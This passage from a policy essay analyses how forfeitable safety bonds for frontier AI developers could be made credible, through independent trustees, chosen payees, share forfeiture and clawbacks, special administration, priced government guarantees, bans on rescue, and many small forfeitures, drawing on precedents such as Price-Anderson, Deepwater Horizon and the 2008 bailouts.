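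In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a formal model of how to govern AI agents, the operator's bond is destroyed after verified harm. This prevents anyone from returning the money later, but it also means that no payee has a reason to demand forfeiture. Outsiders can learn something from the bond's size, because an operator that expects to cause little harm can post a large bond at little expected cost. In return for the bond, the model caps the operator's liability at that amount as long as its agent stays within authorized limits, which would weaken deterrence of the worst disasters.

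Requiring the firm to deposit cash in advance prevents the government from quietly waiving forfeiture, but not from making up the firm's loss through later contracts or a rescue. If taking money already deposited did half as much expected damage as collecting it from the firm after a violation, the largest credible bond would rise from $5 billion to $10 billion.

### Payees who will fight for the money

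A state that expected $800 million from a bond would notice if an agency waived it, and could sue, whereas few taxpayers would notice the waiver of a bond payable to the Treasury. In 2012 Congress promised 80% of the water pollution penalties from the Deepwater Horizon spill to restoring the Gulf Coast, with much of it going to five states. BP did not settle those penalties, for $5.5 billion, until 2015, so for three years the states stood to lose from any discount.

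Congress can also let private people enforce a debt to the public. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower who reports fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the proceeds. The case can go ahead even if the Justice Department declines to join. But the department can ask the court to dismiss it over the whistleblower's objection, a power the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023. A bond statute would have to withhold that power to keep the government from waiving a forfeiture.

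Victims have the strongest claim to a forfeited bond. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis 2026), a model state bill drafted for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm from their models even if they had been careful. Victims could then sue without waiting for an agency. But if a firm skips a test and nobody is hurt, there are no victims to pay, so the bond would need other payees.

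Rival developers would be eager to receive a forfeited bond, and they would also look for breaches. The United States tried something similar with import duties. From 2000, the Byrd Amendment gave the duties on unfairly cheap imports to the American companies that had supported the complaints. The World Trade Organization ruled against the law in 2003, but Congress didn't repeal it until 2006, and even then the government kept paying out duties on goods imported before October 2007. Evidently it is hard to take money away from companies that expect it. But rivals would also have a reason to invent breaches, and they might spend the money on racing ahead.

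Payees who depend on a developer's future payments can also end up protecting it. In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers agreed to make yearly payments to 46 states. Five years later an Illinois judge ordered one of them, Philip Morris, to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. More than thirty state attorneys general then asked for a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it. A safety bond should therefore pay out in a single sum, to people who have no other financial interest in the developer.

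If reclaiming the money from victims or states would cost the government another $1.5 billion in lawsuits and lost votes, the largest credible bond would be $7.5 billion. The payees would have less reason to object if the government used money from a different budget to help the developer.

### Losses for owners and managers

The company can pay in new shares instead of cash, which leaves its cash available for computers. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion must give $4 billion of shares to a public trust after a breach. It issues about 4.2 new shares for every 100 that exist, so the trust owns 4% of the company and the old owners' share falls to 96%.

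The bond should specify a dollar amount rather than a percentage of shares. If news of the breach cuts the company's value to $80 billion, a 4% stake is worth only $3.2 billion, and the trust needs 5% to receive the full $4 billion. The trust should also have to sell the shares within a fixed period. Otherwise the public would own part of the company it is supposed to punish, which would create the same conflicts as a government stake in OpenAI.

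The Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that Sanders also introduced a bill in June 2026 for a public fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The tax would not deter a breach, because careful and careless developers would both owe it, but a similar fund could receive forfeited shares.

Dilution has little effect on the managers who decide whether to run a test. A manager with $50 million in shares loses $2 million when the owners lose 4%, and might gain far more from an early release. The bond therefore also needs a clawback, a contract term that can require managers to return pay they have already received.

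Governments that waited until a rescue to restrict pay have often failed. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, points out that the 2008 bank rescue law banned new golden parachutes (large severance deals) but let executives collect under existing ones. Rick Wagoner, the chief executive of General Motors, left with $20 million in March 2009, after the company accepted more than $17 billion of public money. The insurer AIG paid more than $165 million in retention bonuses within months of its rescue.

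Taking back managers' pay works better when their contracts already allow it. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf. An AI developer could still make up a manager's loss with a raise or a new grant of shares. American securities rules already bar listed companies from reimbursing executives for pay they must return after an accounting error, and a bond rule could include the same ban.

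A rule modeled on bail-in would expose lenders to losses by requiring the developer to issue long-term debt that turns into shares if a forfeiture leaves the company short of capital. Lenders would then have a reason to ask for test results beforehand. But converting debt that isn't due for years doesn't help a company pay this month's electricity bill, so a developer short of cash would still need a loan.

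Owners lose under these rules even if the government keeps the company open. If taking $1 billion in shares did a quarter of the damage of taking $1 billion in cash, the largest credible bond would be $20 billion. An agency could still decline to demand the shares unless a trustee already held them. A generous contract could also restore the value of the 96% that the owners keep.

### Keeping the services without the owners

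British law has a procedure called special administration for companies that provide essential services. A court appoints an administrator whose first duty is to keep the service running. When Bulb, an energy supplier with more than 1.5 million customers, ran out of money in November 2021, the government lent its administrators money to keep buying gas and electricity. A rival, Octopus Energy, took over the customers about a year later.

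An administrator for an AI developer would need control of the trained models, the code and the data center contracts, and the authority to pay key staff to stay. A regulator could require each developer to keep a list of these, much as large banks write living wills. The administrator would then run the models for existing customers while looking for a buyer. These steps could reduce the damage from a collapse to $12 billion, the figure at which the game's limit rises to $25 billion.

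The United States did something similar with General Motors, which filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009. Forty days later, a new company owned mostly by the government bought its best factories and brands, and the old shareholders got nothing.

Owners don't always lose their investment, even when the law allows it. In October 2001 the British government put Railtrack, which owned the country's rail network, into a similar form of administration. The transport secretary said taxpayers would not compensate Railtrack's shareholders. After investors threatened to sue, the government contributed £300 million to a deal that paid shareholders about £2.50 a share, not far below the last traded price.

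Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose permanent public ownership. They would split each failed company in two. A public body like a national laboratory would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. They oppose golden parachutes for executives and investors, and would bring salaries into line with the civil service.

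Schneier and Sanders's plan would keep the services running without rewarding the owners, so it fits well with a safety bond. Its pay rule fits badly because few federal salaries exceed about $200,000, and the engineers who know a model's weaknesses could earn many times that at a surviving competitor. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave. Those departures are acceptable when a company fails because nobody wants to invest in it, but dangerous when its model has just caused a disaster. The government would also become the developer, and a bond that one public body forfeits to another deters very little.

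Ramzanali proposes a public cloud that would preserve a bankrupt firm's computers without rescuing the firm. After a crash, bankruptcy courts might auction data centers cheaply. He suggests that Congress let the national laboratories and state computing centers buy them, building on a National Science Foundation pilot that already gives researchers computing time. He warns public bidders not to push up the price. If a laboratory paid $3 billion for a data center that private buyers valued at $2 billion, the extra $1 billion would rescue the firm's lenders without a vote.

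The Open Markets Institute would rely on ordinary bankruptcy, which it considers impractical for banks but adequate for technology companies. It would also stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or the smaller cloud companies cheaply after a crash. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Matthew Scherer, who wrote the institute's report, describes letting an industry giant absorb a failing competitor as a covert bailout and cites the American airline mergers. But blocking these sales would remove the buyers most able to take over a frontier model quickly, so an administrator would need public money for longer and a collapse would do more damage.

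### A guarantee that the company pays for

A government that expects to help after a disaster can say so in advance and charge firms for it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did this for nuclear power. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and electric companies feared unlimited claims. Congress promised up to $500 million of public money on top of the insurance, capped the operators' liability at the combined $560 million, and charged them a fee.

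The fee gave operators little reason to be careful. The government set it by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, according to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024).

In 1975 Congress began replacing public money with the nuclear industry's own. Operators now buy the largest private policy available. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, every operator in the country must contribute, up to about $160 million per reactor, spread over several years. PolicyRisk's *Price-Anderson Act* notes that the scheme now runs to the end of 2065. Above what the insurers and operators cover, the law commits Congress only to consider what else is needed, so an unwritten government guarantee still covers the largest disasters.

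The scheme's one serious test was the accident at Three Mile Island. Private insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and neither the other operators nor the government had to contribute. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The industry set up its own inspection body within a year, though fear of stricter regulation was probably the main reason.

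A government can guarantee a company's liabilities and still penalize it. The Energy Department covers the accident liability of the contractors that run its nuclear sites, and since 1988 it has also been able to fine them for breaking safety rules. But Congress at first exempted several nonprofit operators of national laboratories from the fines, and they would have been among the hardest contractors to replace.

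Congress created a different scheme for terrorism in 2002, after insurers had stopped covering it. The scheme requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. If insured losses from an attack exceed $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible worth 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The Treasury then pays 80% of the rest, up to a total of $100 billion. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this support, and the Treasury can recover its money later through a surcharge on business policies across the country, whoever caused the loss.

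The Treasury has never paid a claim under the program, so nobody knows how well it would work. Payment also depends on the Treasury Secretary certifying the attack, which gives a politician discretion that an automatic bond would remove. Congress meant the program to last three years but has repeatedly extended it. The 2019 extension runs through the end of 2027.

Several proposals would extend this model to AI. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, recommends a version of Price-Anderson for uses such as health care and transport. Allen proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop now for large, correlated AI losses and phase it in. Both proposals are meant to help the industry grow as well as compensate victims, as Congress intended with Price-Anderson in 1957, which makes low fees likely.

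Trout's 2024 proposal focuses the most on pricing. Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a government indemnity program and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would be surveyed regularly on how likely they are.

The survey uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays experts for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of experts call a risk high, but respondents on average predicted that only 15% would. That answer earns a bonus based on the ratio, 2 to 1. Honesty is then the best strategy for any expert who believes that most others are honest. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.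 Trout would also fine respondents who collude and make sure that most respondents were independent.

The fees would partly fund safety research through another formula, quadratic financing. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If five developers give $1 million each, the project gets $25 million, of which $20 million is public money. If one developer gives $5 million, the project gets no public money. This rewards research that several companies find useful.

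Risk-based fees can address harms that a lawsuit can't. In the earlier hypothetical, a developer saved $100 million by skipping a test, which added $500 million of expected harm. An accurate fee would rise by $500 million, so the developer would lose money by skipping the test. But the fee would rise only if the surveyed experts knew about the skipped test. If they had only a 10% chance of finding out, the expected increase would be $50 million, and the developer would still skip it. Trout himself calls for more evidence on whether the survey works.

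The main objection to a written guarantee is that it confirms the expectation of rescue it is meant to control. In the earlier bank example, lenders who thought a rescue 75% likely charged 30 basis points less than if they had expected no rescue. If the government guaranteed the debt, they would charge 40 less. The company is better off unless the fee for the guarantee exceeds 10 basis points, and fees tend to fall when nothing has gone wrong for a while. Between 1996 and 2006, more than 90% of American banks paid nothing for their deposit insurance.

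Trout replies that the government already bears the risk without being paid, because it can't credibly promise to abandon a critical industry or its victims. This is convincing for victims, whom almost any government would help, but much less so for lenders, since Lehman's creditors lost money. A guarantee that covered only victims would leave lenders exposed to losses and would not refund a forfeited bond.

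### Forbidding rescue

Until 2010 the Federal Reserve could lend to almost any company in an emergency, and it used that power to save AIG. The Dodd-Frank Act limited emergency loans to programs open to many borrowers, barred loans to insolvent borrowers and required the Treasury Secretary's approval. Under the Fed's own rule, at least five companies must be eligible for a program. The Fed therefore couldn't lend to a single failing AI developer, but it could help that developer indirectly by lending to companies that finance data centers.

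Boeing's experience in 2020 shows how much a broad program can do for one company. Congress set aside $17 billion for loans to businesses critical to national security, and many people assumed that most of it was for Boeing, but Boeing never borrowed from it. After the Fed promised to buy corporate bonds, investors became willing to lend again, and Boeing borrowed $25 billion from them.

A legislature can also lift its own ban in a crisis, because its earlier votes don't bind it. In September 2008 the Treasury used an emergency fund to guarantee money market funds, which many people treat like bank accounts. Congress then barred the Treasury from doing so again, but it suspended the ban in March 2020, early in the pandemic.

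Current proposals would not ban bailouts. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports that House Democrats introduced a nonbinding resolution on October 29, 2026, and that Senator Schiff, a Democrat, planned a similar one. The House version opposes emergency lending, capital infusions and golden parachutes. The draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also covers financial institutions that fail because of their exposure to AI. This matters for a bond because the government could rescue the developer's surety or lenders.

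The Open Markets Institute opposes giving AI firms exemptions from ordinary laws as well as public money, and would direct help to workers, retirees and others hurt by a crash. Scherer's *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it* also calls on regulators to commit to no bailouts. These commitments would be hard to define in a statute. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission effectively exempted some data center debt from key rules in the summer of 2026. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits, government purchases of AI and help with foreign sales as forms of bailout already under way. Most of these also help healthy companies, so a ban on rescuing failing ones would not cover them.

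The European Union's state aid rules are the best precedent for limiting such help. Governments generally need the European Commission's approval before they subsidize a company, and a company in difficulty can normally receive rescue aid only once in ten years. The Commission can order a government to recover illegal aid, as it did in 2021 when it told Italy to recover €900 million from the airline Alitalia. But Alitalia was about to close, and the Commission ruled that ITA, the new state-owned airline that took over part of its business, didn't owe the money. A similar American rule would need an enforcer outside the administration, such as a court that could hear complaints from rival companies.

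A ban on rescue can also make a bond harder to collect. Suppose a rescue that canceled the owners' shares would halve the damage from a collapse, from $60 billion to $30 billion. The government could then credibly threaten to take a bond of up to $10 billion, because it could limit the damage if the company failed. If the law forbids the rescue, the largest bond it could credibly threaten to take falls to $5 billion, and an agency that fears a collapse can prevent one only by waiving the bond. Congress would do better to forbid payments to owners than to forbid keeping the company open.

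### Many small forfeitures

Regulators collected hundreds of small coal bonds but settled for 15% of the security that the largest companies had promised, which suggests replacing one large bond with several small ones. In the game-theoretic model, if a breach is worth $3 billion to the developer and has a 50% chance of being proved, deterring it takes a $6 billion bond, which the government would waive.

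Dividing that bond into six parts of $1 billion may not help. Taking each part does $0.6 billion of expected damage. If the government would lose its full $3 billion of credibility by waiving any one part, it takes them all. If it would lose only a sixth as much, or $0.5 billion, it waives them all, and the limit for the six parts together is still $5 billion. The government's full credibility is unlikely to be at stake each time, because a small waiver would probably attract less attention than a large one.

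Small forfeitures are more useful when a breach continues. Suppose a developer gains $500 million a month by skipping required monitoring, and each month it risks losing one of six separate $1 billion bonds. After the first forfeiture, it can avoid another by starting to monitor, so the government may never have to take the other five.

Daily fines work on the same principle. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would make developers join a federal testing program and impose heavy fines for each day of noncompliance. The European Commission used daily fines against Microsoft, which took until late 2007 to comply fully with a 2004 order to share technical information with competitors. The Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million in 2006 and €899 million in 2008, later cut to €860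 million. It collected the money from one of the world's most important companies, but the daily amounts were small enough for Microsoft to hold out for years.

A single early release is harder to deter, because the developer receives the whole $3 billion at once. The regulator could attach bonds to the steps before it, such as filing a test plan, giving auditors access and publishing results. These steps leave records, so breaches are easier to prove. With six steps and a 90% chance of proof for each, bonds of about $0.56 billion per step would deter a developer from skipping them all. The government would collect the total of about $3.3 billion even if it treated all six as one decision. Most of the improvement comes from better evidence, not from dividing the bond.

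### Comparing and combining the designs

The last column of the table uses the assumptions given above.

| Design | Effect on waiver | Effect on offset | Effect on rescue | Easiest way round it | Largest credible bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash with an independent trustee | Prevents a quiet one | None | None | Pressure on the auditor, or a new law | $10 billion |
| Payment to victims, states or rivals | Makes it costly | None | None | Help from another budget | $7.5 billion |
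| Shares and clawed-back pay | None, unless a trustee holds the shares | None | Owners lose even if the company survives | New share grants, generous contracts | $20 billion |
| Services without the owners | Makes it less tempting | None | Saves the services only | Compensation for shareholders | $25 billion |
| Priced guarantee | None | None | Sets terms and a fee | Fees set too low | $5 billion |
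| Ban on rescue | May make it more tempting | Small, unless the law covers subsidies | Prevents it until repeal | Broad lending programs, or a new law | $5 billion |
| Many small forfeitures | Makes each one less tempting | None | Makes one less likely | A single settlement for all of them | $5 billion or more in total |

Some of the designs work better together. For example, the government in the game would waive the $6 billion bond, but it collects if the developer posts half in cash and half in shares and a trustee holds both. Taking the cash does $1.8 billion of expected damage, even without counting the benefit of depositing it early, and taking the shares does about $0.45 billion. The total of $2.25 billion is less than the $3 billion that keeping its word is worth to the government. The developer therefore expects to lose $3 billion, as much as it would gain.

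This arrangement still leaves the government free to offset the developer's loss through later contracts. If the developer expects those contracts to return 40% of its loss, its expected loss falls to $1.8 billion and the breach becomes profitable again. Congress could require agencies to publish the price and the rejected bids for any contract, loan or license they give the developer in the five years after a forfeiture. An inspector general or a losing bidder could then check whether the developer had received special terms. Military contracts would be the hardest to check, because agencies keep many of their details secret.
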